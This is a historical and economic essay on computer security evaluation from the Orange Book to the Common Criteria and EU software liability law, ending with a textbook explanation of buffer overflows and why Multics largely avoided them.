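From 1985, evaluators and companies debated these questions on an electronic forum that eventually held more than 2,500 entries. In March 1988, one contributor defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". One dispute about Multics was over whether the system had to erase a block of memory when one user gave it up or could wait until just before another user received it. Either way, the second user would never see the old data.

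The centre treated its decisions on such points as precedents. Each one went through rounds of proposal, comment and revision that could take anywhere from weeks to years. Meanwhile the company had to commit to a design, and a wrong guess was expensive to correct. The evaluators could not safely advise it, because the centre might later overrule them and worried that advice might count as the government directing a contractor. Many evaluators were recent graduates, and some companies thought the evaluators knew too little about building products to help anyway.

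The decisions nearly always added requirements, which people in the field called *criteria creep*. Earl Boebert, who had managed Honeywell's special Multics projects, considered it a basic flaw in the scheme. If threats grew between 1981 and 1983, evaluators would interpret the same class's requirements more strictly in 1983, and a company that applied then would pay more for its rating than a competitor that had applied in 1981. Freezing the requirements would have been fairer to the later company, but the centre would then have been approving outdated protection. Evaluating the older product again would have made the first company pay twice.

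Disputes over documents followed a similar course. For C2 and B1, the criteria required manuals for users and administrators, test records and a brief account of the design. By the mid-1980s, evaluators wanted full design documents even at these levels because they could not otherwise understand the products. Companies often had incomplete or outdated documents, so they hired people to write new ones. According to Lipner, the new documents satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the developers.

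The evaluators had good reasons to demand documentation at the higher classes, where the rating depended on understanding the design, and Bell's experience with Multics shows how badly some documents needed work. The case was weaker at C2. A description that a contractor wrote after finishing the product might help an evaluator understand it, but it did little for the customer's security. Sibert defended the evaluators by saying that they had applied the book of requirements they were given, and that if its authors had meant something else, they should have written it differently.

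The strict ladder also produced odd results. KVM, the kernel for IBM mainframes, was one of the authors' own examples of an A1 system. It kept virtual machines apart, but when several people shared one, it could not tell which of them was using it. It therefore failed the requirement to hold individuals accountable, which applied from C2 upwards. Schaefer wrote that on a strict reading it would have received a D, the rating for a product that failed every class. MITRE's menu would have avoided this. Schaefer still thought the ladder was the right choice, because buyers would have struggled to compare products under a menu.

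### IBM's RACF

The Orange Book's writers used RACF, IBM's security add-on for its mainframes, as their standard example of a C2 product, but in 1984 the centre rated it only C1. Accounts of why differ. Lipner, who worked for a competitor at the time, remembers that discussion centred on object reuse, the requirement that a new file not contain data left over from a deleted one. IBM's engineers thought clearing the storage would slow their customers' machines too much. ACF2, a competing add-on, included this control and received a C2 rating at about the same time.

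Schaefer blames the log of security events instead. IBM knew its customers wanted to be able to switch the log off to make their systems faster, but the C2 rules did not allow this. Schaefer was closer to the events, since he presented the certificate to IBM himself, and he was more embarrassed about it than IBM's representative was. But Lipner notes that the available documents do not give the reason, and RACF may have failed on both points.

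On either account, IBM preferred speed to a higher rating because it thought its customers did. Twelve years earlier, the Anderson panel had reported that most customers would not pay for the computer time needed to erase old data. IBM's product was the only one ever to receive a C1 rating.

### The record from 1984 to 1998

Lipner counted 76 completed evaluations over the life of the scheme.

| Class | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
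|---|---|
| C1 | 1 |
| C2 | 32 |
| B1 | 28 |
| B2 | 6 |
| B3 | 5 |
| A1 | 4 |
| Total | 76 |

C2 and B1 account for 60 of the 76 evaluations. The total includes new versions of the same product and some databases and network components, so the number of different operating systems was smaller. The centre had completed only 20 evaluations by the end of 1990, fewer than three a year. By then, Multics and SCOMP were the only general-purpose operating systems rated B2 or higher, and a secure local network product had also reached B2.

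Some military customers wanted high ratings they didn't need. Schaefer recalls many contracts that demanded an A1 system for sites where a B1 system would have been enough, because every user already had clearance for almost everything on the machine. At least one contract demanded an A2 system, a class that did not exist, so that the purchase would not become obsolete. In another case, the Air Force asked for a B2 system, and a procurement officer refused on the grounds that the requirement was anticompetitive, since only Multics qualified. Schell had wanted strictly ordered classes to help purchasing officers, but the ordering did not help when a class had only one product.

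Labelled systems were confusing to use, and Schaefer could not get even the centre's own director or most of its office chiefs to work on any product from the list, including the centre's Multics machine.

In July 1987, the government tried to create demand for the lower security classes. NTISSC, a federal committee on information security, issued its *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987), which made class C2, known as controlled access protection, the minimum for computers in executive agencies and their contractors. Agencies had five years to comply, and the centre's slogan was "C2 by '92".

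The number of evaluations did rise, but mostly after the deadline. The centre completed at most six a year up to 1993, then 17 in 1994 and 11 in 1995. Lipner thinks the policy worked, partly because most companies had their standard operating systems rated at C2, so a government customer could hardly buy an unrated one. But a rating could mean little in practice. MacKenzie and Pottinger point out that, as of summer 1996, the C2 rating for Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to a computer with no network connection and with its floppy disk drives disabled.

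The policy also marked the end of the centre's original theory. Companies reached C2, and some added labels for B1, but almost none went further. By 1990, it was clear that commercial customers did not need mandatory controls and would not use them. The strong classes continued mainly through new versions of SCOMP and of a secure Unix-like system that IBM had abandoned.

Lipner allows that the Orange Book may have done some good at the lower end. Individual logins, access controls and security logs are now standard in operating systems, and the ratings encouraged manufacturers to include them. He leaves open whether manufacturers would have added them anyway.

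### Digital's VAX kernel

DEC made the most serious attempt by a large manufacturer to reach A1. It conceived its VAX security kernel in 1981, judged the project feasible in 1982 and had a research prototype running by 1984. Outside customers did not begin full field tests until late 1989. The tests went well, and the team believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating, although they had never finished the formal specification. DEC cancelled the product in 1990.

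By then the VAX models for which DEC had designed the kernel were near the end of their commercial life, and slow and expensive compared with the company's newest machines. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the usual way of connecting computers in an office, and potential customers complained. The larger problem was that the kernel made time-sharing secure just as many customers were moving to individual workstations. DEC planned to add networking and graphical displays, but these would have required more development and a harder evaluation.

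Lipner, the manager responsible, concluded that cancelling the kernel was a better business decision than selling it at a loss. Export controls added to his doubts about the market, though some of his colleagues thought there were enough customers. DEC never put the kernel on sale, so nobody can know who was right, and Lipner's account is also a defence of his own decision. But the old hardware and missing network support would have hurt sales whatever the rating.

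### Honeywell's SCOMP and IBM's Xenix

SCOMP is better evidence of demand because Honeywell finished and sold it. In 1985 it became the first system with an A1 rating. The verification tools were slow and could not process the whole specification, so people had to do much of the analysis by hand. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original machines and never recovered its costs.

When Honeywell planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that the market for an A1 system would be at most 5 per cent larger than for a B3 system. A1 required the same functions as B3 and essentially added only the formal proof. Honeywell dropped the proof and aimed for B3. The estimate shows that Honeywell expected almost no customers to pay for mathematical evidence, though it does not show how much they valued security in general.

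IBM built a B2 version of Xenix, a form of Unix for personal computers, in the mid-1980s. It then gave the system to Trusted Information Systems, a consulting company Walker had founded, instead of continuing to market it. The company took the system through two B2 evaluations.

### The vicious circle

MacKenzie and Pottinger describe these failures as a vicious circle. A company spent years developing a demonstrably secure system, and then the centre could take years more to evaluate it. By the time the product reached the market, it was more expensive than its ordinary competitors and technically behind them. Buyers who had asked for strong security in their requests for proposals waived or weakened the requirement and bought the newer, cheaper system. Low sales spread the development cost over fewer copies, which kept prices high and discouraged other companies from developing secure systems.

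Updates made this worse, because a rating applied to one version, and by the end of a long evaluation the company was usually selling a later one. The centre created a programme that let companies keep their ratings when they updated products in the lower classes, but while Schaefer was there it could not agree on how to do this for B2 and above. After Multics received its rating, each change to its security software needed a second, separate audit and another round of security tests, which made even small improvements more expensive.

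The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson makes a similar argument in *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter of his textbook on security engineering. The Defense Department believed it paid high prices for secure computers because the market was small, and hoped common standards would enlarge it. But evaluations took two or three years, so the rated products were always obsolete, and the market stayed small.

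Participants disagree about which part of the circle mattered most. Schaefer thinks slow and unpredictable evaluations drove companies away, because they could not tell what a rating would cost or when they would get it. Lipner puts more weight on the lack of customers. The evidence supports Lipner for the highest classes. SCOMP had its rating by 1985 but sold fewer than 30 machines, and DEC's kernel was late and out of date before it had an A1 rating. A faster centre would have helped, but it could not have created customers for a time-sharing system without a network connection. Schaefer's explanation fits C2 and B1 better, because companies wanted those ratings and complained mainly about the cost and uncertainty of getting them.

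### The Common Criteria

Other countries had different objections. The American centre evaluated only American companies' products, so other governments set up their own schemes, and a company selling on both sides of the Atlantic might have to pay for two evaluations. European specialists, especially in Britain, also disliked how the Orange Book tied functions to assurance. A simple device that did one job, with very strong evidence that it was secure, had no suitable class because the high classes also required many functions. Those functions made systems larger, and the specialists thought this was one reason proofs were so difficult.

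The European scheme separated functions from assurance, and the United States and its allies adopted this approach when they agreed on a common standard in the 1990s. That standard, the *Common Criteria*, replaced both the Orange Book and the European scheme in 1999. It works much like the menu that Schell had defeated in the early 1980s. A *protection profile* sets out the security requirements for a type of product, such as a smartcard or a firewall, and anybody may propose one. The company then writes a more specific version for its own product, and a laboratory checks the product against it. The thoroughness of the check is rated separately, from EAL1, which requires only functional tests, to EAL7, which requires a formally verified design.

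Under the Orange Book, the government that meant to rely on a product had its own agency judge it. Now the company chose and paid the laboratory that did so. According to *Assurance and Sustainability*, companies began to look for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions, charge the least or finish soonest. Governments could in theory withdraw the licence of a laboratory that cut corners, but none ever did under the European scheme where this arrangement began.

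A company could also help write a profile that covered what its product already did well and left out the rest, including most of an operating system. Buyers saw the certificate and seldom read the profile. The Common Criteria did not cover the strength of encryption methods or the administrative procedures around a product, and were hard to apply to software that received security patches every month.

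Evaluations remained slow and expensive. In Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007), Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, said the scheme was sound, and certainly no worse than other kinds of inspection, but "not cost-effective". The director of the American scheme said in the same article that defending it was a full-time effort.

The most damaging evidence against the evaluations came from independent researchers, who began in the late 1990s to look for vulnerabilities in commercial products and publish what they found. Lipner reports that evaluated products did no better under attack than others. By 2005, some of the national schemes were questioning whether their evaluations worked. They eventually concluded that examining design documents in detail, which had caused much trouble since the 1980s, brought no benefit.

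The Common Criteria have done better in some specialised markets. Smartcards and devices that store encryption keys have a narrow purpose, and banking rules or signature laws often require a certificate. In 2020, 85 of the 1,472 certified products had reached EAL6 or higher. SCOMP's descendant, the STOP operating system, also survived. BAE Systems (2012) announced that it had certified a version at EAL4+. This is a middling level on the scale, but according to the company it was the highest that governments recognised under their mutual agreements.

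In March 2014, NIAP, the American scheme that succeeded the centre of 1981, announced that it would no longer evaluate operating systems broadly, because the security benefit did not justify the cost. It would instead run tightly specified tests of particular features. It published its new profile for operating systems the following year. *Protection Profile for General Purpose Operating Systems* (2022) added two-factor authentication, and version 5.0 is dated 20 March 2026. A test against such a profile can confirm that an operating system asks for a second proof of identity, but not that an intruder has no way around the login, which is what the 1972 panel had wanted an evaluation to establish.

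## Why sellers and buyers did not pay for security

The Orange Book's designers expected customers to buy secure computers once they could identify them, but SCOMP received the highest rating and hardly sold. Around 2000, a few researchers began to look for an economic explanation. The best known was Ross Anderson, the Cambridge critic of the Common Criteria (not James Anderson of the 1972 Air Force panel). His paper *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) argued that bad incentives caused at least as much insecurity as technical weakness did. He reasoned mostly from cases, and later researchers collected data that test parts of his argument.

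### Buyers cannot see what they are paying for

A buyer can measure a computer's speed or try its features, but cannot see whether a stranger could break into it. Ross Anderson applied the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument about used cars to security.

Suppose a secure product costs 900 to make and is worth 1,000 to a buyer, while an insecure one costs 400 and is worth 600. Half the products are of each kind. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they offer about 800, the average of the two values. At that price the maker of the insecure product earns 400 on each sale, but the maker of the secure one loses 100 and leaves the market. Once buyers notice that only insecure products remain, they offer no more than 600.

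The result depends on what buyers expect. If they believe that a share *q* of the products is secure, they will offer

1,000*q* + 600(1 − *q*) = 600 + 400*q*

This covers the secure maker's cost of 900 only if *q* is at least three quarters. A market where most products are secure can therefore stay that way, but where most are insecure, a newcomer with a better product gets the price of a worse one.

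In this example, security adds 400 to the product's value but 500 to its cost, so an informed buyer who could get either product at cost would choose the insecure one, gaining 200 instead of 100. If the insecure product cost 550 to make, the same buyer would choose the secure one, gaining 100 instead of 50. In both cases, buyers who could not tell the products apart would offer 800, and the secure maker would leave the market. The failure of secure products therefore does not show whether informed customers would have wanted them.

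An honest maker can try to prove that its product is good, and in some trades this works. American insurers set up a joint testing laboratory in 1894 because they feared fires from electric light bulbs, and it began approving security products in 1913. As *Assurance and Sustainability* explains, insurers pay for much of the damage from fires and burglaries, so they have a reason to want honest tests, even though the laboratories also earn fees from manufacturers. No group with a similar incentive backed the Common Criteria. Ross Anderson added that a certificate could even harm the user. If someone forges a customer's digital signature, the customer may need experts to examine how the signing device works, but a court may be less willing to order the maker to hand over the documents if the device is certified.

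A warranty is another possible signal, since a maker that knows its product is secure expects to pay less compensation than one that knows it is not. Malware News reports that up to a quarter of security products for laptops and similar devices now come with a warranty. It also reports that Woods, a researcher at a cyber insurer, thinks software buyers still struggle to tell secure products from insecure ones.

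Akerlof's model assumes that sellers know the quality of what they sell. The 2010 blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation*, on Financial Cryptography, objects that sellers of security are as ignorant as their customers. It cites a survey in which nearly all companies rated their own security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. Honeywell's early confidence in Multics supports this objection. If sellers do not know how secure their products are, forcing them to reveal what they know will achieve little, and somebody has to analyse or attack the products to find out.

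Akerlof's model is easier to illustrate than to test, because a proper test would need an independent measure of how secure each product is. Nobody has such a measure, which is why buyers cannot tell which products are secure. The model fits the record of the rating schemes well, but so does the simpler explanation that customers did not care about security.

### Much of the harm falls on other people

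Ross Anderson's strongest evidence came from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud while spending less on security, which suggests that the liability rule made them spend more effectively, though four countries are a small sample and their banks differed in other ways.

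Sometimes the person who could prevent an attack loses nothing from it. In early 2000 attackers took over many computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian pointed out that people might pay $100 for software to protect their own machines, but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to keep those machines from attacking Amazon or Microsoft.

Suppose an attacker hijacks 10,000 home computers and uses them to shut down a shop's website, costing the shop $1 million, or $100 per computer. If protective software costs $10 a copy, the owners could have prevented the whole loss for $100,000. But if the hijacking costs each owner only a dollar's worth of slower service, none of them has a reason to spend the $10.

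Economists call such a side effect on others an *externality*. According to *Information Security Economics*, Camp and Wolfram compared insecure computers to air pollution in 2000 and proposed tradable credits for vulnerabilities, modeled on carbon credits. Varian wanted to charge the operators of the networks that the floods came from, since they could press their customers to install protection. Neither proposal became general law, and the problem returned in 2016 with Mirai, a program that took over cameras and other household devices by trying their factory-set passwords. In a 2026 lecture at the University of Edinburgh, Woods and Li gave the default passwords as the technical explanation and, as the economic one, that manufacturers made more money by shipping devices that way.

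The makers of software are in a similar position to the owners of hijacked computers. Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, expressed a maker's costs when somebody announces a flaw in its product as

cost to the maker = cost of the patch + λ × cost to the users

λ (lambda) is the share of users' losses that comes back to the maker through lost sales, a damaged reputation or legal liability. Suppose a flaw will cost users $50 million, a patch will cost the maker $1 million, and avoiding the flaw would have cost the maker $5 million. Prevention is better for society, but it pays for the maker only if 1 + 50λ is greater than 5, so λ has to exceed 8 per cent.

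Telang and Wattal looked for evidence of these costs in share prices with an *event study*, which compares a share's movement when news appears with the movement predicted from its usual relationship to the market. If a share that usually matches the market falls 0.5 per cent when the market rises 1 per cent, its *abnormal return* is −1.5 per cent. They collected 146 announcements of flaws in the products of 18 listed companies over about five years. On the day of the announcement, the maker's shares lost an average of 0.63 per cent, or $0.86 billion in market value. The loss was about 0.8 percentage points larger when no patch was ready. Losses were also larger for flaws that exposed confidential data, but not for flaws found by outsiders.

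Software makers therefore had some financial reason to avoid flaws. The dollar figure implies an average company value of about $137 billion, so it mostly describes the largest firms. The percentage is small enough for an ordinary day's trading to hide it, and the sample included only flaws that newspapers and industry sources had reported. Telang and Wattal also did not measure whether the companies later wrote more secure software.

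Publicity did lead makers to repair flaws faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Vendor Response to Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2005) studied how makers respond when a flaw is published before a patch exists. In the version published in 2010, disclosure made a maker about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This is good evidence that makers respond to pressure, but it covers only repairs, and the Air Force panel had shown in 1972 how little repairs could achieve.

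Other researchers have done event studies of breached companies. Ford (2021) examined 45 breaches at listed European companies between 2017 and 2019. Some share prices fell in the days around the announcement, and one company became insolvent. In a sample this small, one extreme case can distort the average. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Cyber Data Breaches and Their Resulting Effects* covers almost 4,000 breaches at public companies worldwide from 1990 to 2019. Prices also fell over the first few days, but by less than many earlier, smaller studies had found. In *Do security breaches matter?*, which uses American data from 2005 to 2017, prices typically fell just before the news came out and rose just after it, often by more than they had fallen. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, found larger falls at companies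 from which the public expects more privacy.

Most of these studies find that a company's share price typically does fall after a breach, but only slightly and briefly. Researchers cannot tell from share prices whether the fall is small because breaches do little harm or because they harm customers, whose losses never reach the shareholders.

### The first product to ship tends to win

As more people use a type of computer, other companies write more programs for it, which makes it more useful to the next buyer. Ross Anderson pointed to two other features of the software business that strengthen this *network effect*. The first copy of a program may cost millions and later copies almost nothing, and customers who have bought programs and trained their staff find it expensive to switch. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant company, so a maker that spends an extra year on security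 may find that a competitor already dominates.

Suppose a firm with 100 employees pays $150 per employee for an office program, or $15,000 in all. A rival offers a more secure program for free, but converting files and retraining staff would cost $20,000. The firm will switch only if it values the extra security at more than $5,000. The established maker can therefore keep the customer even if its product is a good deal less secure.

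Ross Anderson summarised the resulting policy, which people then associated with Microsoft, as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and he thought it perfectly rational. A company in such a race also has to attract developers to write programs for its system. DEC and Honeywell had tried to sell mandatory access controls as an advantage, but strict controls make developers' work harder. Windows 95 and 98 had little or no security support. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privileges, which made the controls largely irrelevant.

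This also weakened the case for the security kernel. Anderson imagined a large product with a million bugs, each of which takes a tester a billion hours on average to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug a year:

1,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1

A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year will find about 10,000 bugs, but the chance that these include the one bug an attacker finds in 1,000 hours is only about 1 per cent. (Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, which would require 100 million hours.) So 10,000 times as much testing gives almost no protection against that attacker. The calculation assumes that everybody finds bugs at random, whereas real testers look where they expect trouble. It also assumes that every bug is useful to an attacker. Anderson noted that if only one bug in a hundred affected security, the attacker would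 need about 100 helpers, which is still far less effort than the defence required.

He acknowledged that a small enough kernel would avoid this problem. But he did not expect makers to adopt one soon, because it would make applications harder to write.

Anderson's account explains several products with one idea, and it correctly implies that a company may focus more on security once it has won its market, as Microsoft did from 2002. But he was mostly explaining outcomes he already knew, and nobody can rerun the competition between operating systems with a secure one arriving first. Multics had better protection than its rivals, but it also ran on expensive machines, so its failure may be weak evidence about the price of security.

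### Licences leave the loss with the customer

Legal liability could raise λ, but software makers have largely removed it through licences that customers click to accept, which limit what the maker will pay if the program fails. Telang and Wattal also noted a general belief among makers, customers and American courts that software is unusually complex and will probably have some defects. A car maker that used the same excuse for faulty brakes would probably fail today, but the car industry disclaimed responsibility for safety for decades. According to *Assurance and Sustainability*, car companies competed on chromium trim instead of seat belts until Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* spurred Congress to act, and a federal safety agency followed in 1970.

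A software contract can limit what a seller owes when its product fails. In July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company, distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled some 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract capped any liability in the single-digit millions of dollars. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue parts of its case, including a claim of gross negligence, which such caps often do not cover. Most customers, unlike Delta, cannot afford to test a contract in court.

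People whose data a company loses rarely hold it to account either. *Measuring the Cost of Software Vulnerabilities* cites earlier research that only about 4 per cent of reported data breaches led to litigation in American federal courts. The figure leaves out state courts and private settlements, and a breach that harmed nobody should not lead to a lawsuit. It still suggests that a company deciding how much to spend on security need not worry much about being sued.

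Better evidence on liability would require two similar software markets with different rules. The cash machine comparison comes closest, but it concerned the burden of proof, and ordinary commercial software never had a rule like the American one for banks.

### The case for buying little security

In *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004), Butler Lampson, who introduced the term covert channel in 1973, asked why almost all systems were still extremely vulnerable after thirty years of research. He answered that people did not buy real security because the danger was small and security was a nuisance, and he thought they had mostly chosen well. A secure system takes longer to build, so it has fewer features. Somebody also has to set it up, and careful settings bring no benefit until an attack comes. He mentioned a large company where more than half the database servers had a blank administrator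 password.

Lampson compared computers with houses and shops, where most locks would not stop a determined burglar but don't need to, because the police catch enough burglars to make burglary unattractive. Banks can protect valuables almost perfectly in safe-deposit boxes, but people use the boxes only for things they seldom need. Lampson's rule was to compare the price of better protection with the cost of recovering from a loss multiplied by the probability of that loss. If a break-in would cost $20,000 and the chance of one is 2 per cent a year, protection that costs more than $400 a year is not worth buying. Credit card companies routinely make this kind of calculation. He thought that military thinking had misled people working on computer security, because armies have more to lose and cannot call the police. In a 2015 conference talk, *Perspectives on Security*, he called the continued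 search for perfection "misguided".

The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko asked in *Providing Security With Insecure Systems* (2010) why none of the long-predicted computer disasters had happened and why the world was doing so well with such poor systems. He concluded that people could not build secure systems and would not tolerate them if they could, because they want more flexibility than formal rules allow. Society copes by surrounding computers with older safeguards. A forged signature on a fax can seldom do serious harm because the fax is only one step in a deal that also involves meetings, telephone calls and bank transfers. Electronic voting machines are suspect, but a paper record lets officials check the count afterwards. Attackers also make mistakes, particularly when they need accomplices to launder stolen money.

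He advised slowing down risky transactions, keeping logs that intruders cannot alter, and building systems out of many different parts so that attackers find them hard to understand. The 1972 panel had advised the opposite. In a 2019 interview with Communications of the ACM, however, he saw a use for formal verification in small systems that restore data after an attack.

In extracts from his essay of that year, quoted in Fabius Maximus' *Why hackers haven’t destroyed America* (2019), Odlyzko called a "digital Pearl Harbor" almost certain, but compared it with hurricanes, terrorism and financial crashes, which had done more damage so far. He also observed that programming errors and operators' mistakes had caused most of the prominent computer failures, and that companies eroded privacy mainly by collecting data on purpose, which better security would not prevent.

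The argument shows that buyers chose sensibly only if they knew roughly what they stood to lose and bore most of the loss themselves. Lampson himself later doubted the first condition, writing that organisations do not know the important quantities, cannot make good decisions, and tend to swing between too much security and too little (Lampson 2009). They also do not measure the time their staff spend on security, so they do not demand products that are easier to use. The second condition fails for hijacked home computers and for many thefts of personal data. Odlyzko's comparisons with hurricanes concern the total harm to society, which can be tolerable even when it falls on people who had no say in the decision.

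Odlyzko's best evidence also partly undermines his conclusion. He pointed out that familiar measures such as backups, two-factor authentication and staff training could have prevented most damaging attacks. Companies did not take them, and nothing terrible followed, so he inferred that security was not very important. But if the measures required little money or effort and the attacks did real damage, the companies should have taken them. His inference holds only if the measures take more staff time and cause more inconvenience than they appear to, and Lampson had found that few organisations keep track of either. Odlyzko conceded that the companies that suffered the largest thefts of personal data had misjudged the risk and now knew it.

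Odlyzko's argument is more persuasive against the expensive remedies of the 1970s and 1980s. An ordinary business had little reason to buy a verified kernel when much simpler measures could have stopped most attacks on it. He did not mean the argument to apply to the armed forces, whose secrets have no market price, and he left attacks by foreign states to governments.

### What the losses come to

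Lampson wrote in 2004 that no accurate figures existed for the cost of security failures. Then as now, companies kept most failures quiet out of embarrassment, and the experts and anti-virus companies who spoke to the press had a strong incentive to exaggerate.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 860,000 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about 0.06 per cent of American economic output. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would be an ordinary cost of doing business for the country as a whole, as Odlyzko argued. Investment fraud accounted for about $6.6 billion, and in many of these cases the victims sent the money themselves, so a more secure operating system would not have helped. But the total leaves out many losses. It includes only about $12 million from ransomware, in which attackers lock up an organisation's files and demand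 payment, because the FBI's figure excludes lost business, wages and equipment and many victims never report to it.

At the other extreme, a widely repeated forecast by the research firm Cybersecurity Ventures put the worldwide cost of cybercrime at $10.5 trillion in 2025, or roughly 9 per cent of world output. The firm extrapolated this figure from its own estimate of $6 trillion for 2021 by assuming growth of 15 per cent a year (6 × 1.15⁴ ≈ 10.5). The forecast's accuracy therefore depends on an earlier estimate that nobody outside the firm can check.

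Surveys produce large errors too. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research showed in 2011 that one answer can add billions of dollars to an estimate of losses. If a survey of 1,000 people represents a population of 200 million, each respondent stands for 200,000 people. One respondent who claims to have lost $50,000, truthfully or not, adds $10 billion to the national total. Nobody can report a negative loss to cancel out an exaggerated one, so such errors push the estimate upwards.

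Estimates for single incidents are more reliable because an analyst can count idle factories and missed deliveries. In the late summer of 2025 a cyberattack stopped production at the car maker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that assesses large incidents, estimated that the attack cost about £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. The company bore more than half of the cost, and the rest fell on suppliers, dealers and local businesses, which had no influence over its security. The shutdown also reduced national output. The Office for National Statistics reported that British GDP fell by 0.1 per cent in September 2025, mostly because motor vehicle production dropped by more than a quarter. The country could absorb a loss of that size, as Odlyzko would expect, but a small supplier that lost its main customer for five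 weeks could not spread its loss across the economy.

Past losses may also be a poor guide to future ones. In *Why Internet Security Is So Bad*, Schneier (2019) accepted that poor security had not hurt people enough to become an issue. He worried that this would change as computers gained control of physical things, making security a matter of life and death.

### Liability law at the end of 2026

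The European Union has moved furthest towards making software companies pay for the harm their products cause. Its Product Liability Directive of 1985 made manufacturers responsible for defective products without proof of negligence, but lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product. A revised directive, adopted in October 2024, explicitly includes software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that come onto the market after that date.

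Under the revised rules, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its cybersecurity. A manufacturer can be liable if it fails to supply security updates while the product is under its control, even if a criminal exploited the weakness. A licence cannot exclude this liability. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and in some cases may presume a defect when the technical facts are too difficult for the victim to prove. A similar rule made American banks careful about cash machines.

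The directive is narrow, however. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of private data. A company cannot claim for a month's lost production, and a person cannot claim just because a stranger has read their records. Free software that developers supply outside any business is exempt. The directive would not cover most of the losses in the Jaguar Land Rover case.

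The Cyber Resilience Act regulates products before anything goes wrong. It came into force in December 2024 and covers most hardware and software that can connect to a network. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027 they must also sell only products free of known exploitable flaws, choose secure default settings and normally provide security updates for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of a company's worldwide sales, whichever is higher.

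The rule on default settings addresses the weakness that Mirai used, and the fines give manufacturers a reason to care about harm to third parties. The Act does less for buyers who cannot judge quality. Manufacturers may assess most products themselves, and only the more sensitive categories need an outside examiner, so buyers will usually still have to rely on the seller's word.

In its March 2023 cybersecurity strategy, the Biden administration proposed a law to make software companies liable for insecure products, with protection for those that followed good practice. Congress has not passed such a law. The government instead required its own software suppliers to attest that they had developed their products securely. In June 2025 President Trump cancelled plans to make suppliers submit evidence for the government to check, and in January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the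 general requirement for attestations and let each agency decide whether to ask for them. American customers still depend mainly on contracts, and on courts that are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses.

European rules may still affect products sold in America. *Assurance and Sustainability* describes how this happened with cars. American law does not require independent safety tests, but most American manufacturers have their domestic models tested anyway, because American courts judge accident claims by the standard European practice set. Software companies will have less reason to get independent tests as long as their licences keep most claims out of court.

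## How C, Unix and the personal computer made insecurity hard to undo

New laws can change what a software company owes its customers without changing the software those customers already run. Much of that software descends from a few designs of the 1970s and early 1980s, whose makers left out protection to save money, memory or time. The buffer overflow, which Multics had largely avoided, became common this way in the systems that outsold Multics.

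### How a buffer overflow works

When one routine in a program calls another, the computer stores a *return address*, the location of the instruction at which the first routine should resume. It keeps this address in an area of memory called the *stack*, together with the second routine's variables. On most computers the stack grows towards lower-numbered cells, so the return address ends up above the variables. Programs fill a buffer from lower cells to higher ones.

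Suppose a routine reads a user's name and reserves eight cells for it.

| Cells | Purpose | After the name "ALICE" | After a 16-character name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1007 | Buffer for the name | ALICE, an end marker and two unused cells | Characters 1 to 8 |
| 1008–1011 | Record of whether the user gave the right password | Unchanged | Characters 9 to 12 |
| 1012–1015 | Return address | 5200, in the calling routine | Characters 13 to 16 |

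The routine copies characters until the input ends and never counts them. An attacker can therefore send 16 characters, the last four of which overwrite the return address with the number 1000. When the routine finishes, the processor jumps to cell 1000, the start of the buffer, and runs whatever the attacker put there as if it were part of the program. Eight cells are too few for a useful attack, but real buffers often hold hundreds of characters.

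The attacker does not always need the return address. In this example, a 12-character name is enough to change the record of the password check. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar case, in which a program with a list of 100 numbers writes to the 101st place and changes an unrelated variable. In the flaw that the Air Force panel described in 1972, by contrast, the user directly supplied the wrong address.

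### Why Multics had so few overflows

Karger and Schell found essentially no buffer overflows in the published history of Multics security problems. People had looked for flaws, and MIT had published lists of the holes it repaired, but those holes were of other kinds.

One reason was the programming language. MIT and its partners wrote most of Multics in PL/I, in which every string has a maximum length. If a program copies 16 characters into a string of eight, the compiled code automatically keeps the first eight and drops the rest. In C, the language of Unix, a string has no stated maximum, and a program finds its end by searching for a zero byte. Karger and Schell wrote that programmers would have to work very hard to create a buffer overflow in PL/I and to avoid one in C.

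The hardware also helped. The processor refused to run memory that Multics had marked as data, which would have stopped the jump to cell 1000. Multics kept data in separate segments, and a program that ran off the end of one caused a fault instead of reaching the next. Its stacks grew towards higher-numbered cells, so the return address in the example would have been below the buffer, and the extra characters would have spilled into unused memory.

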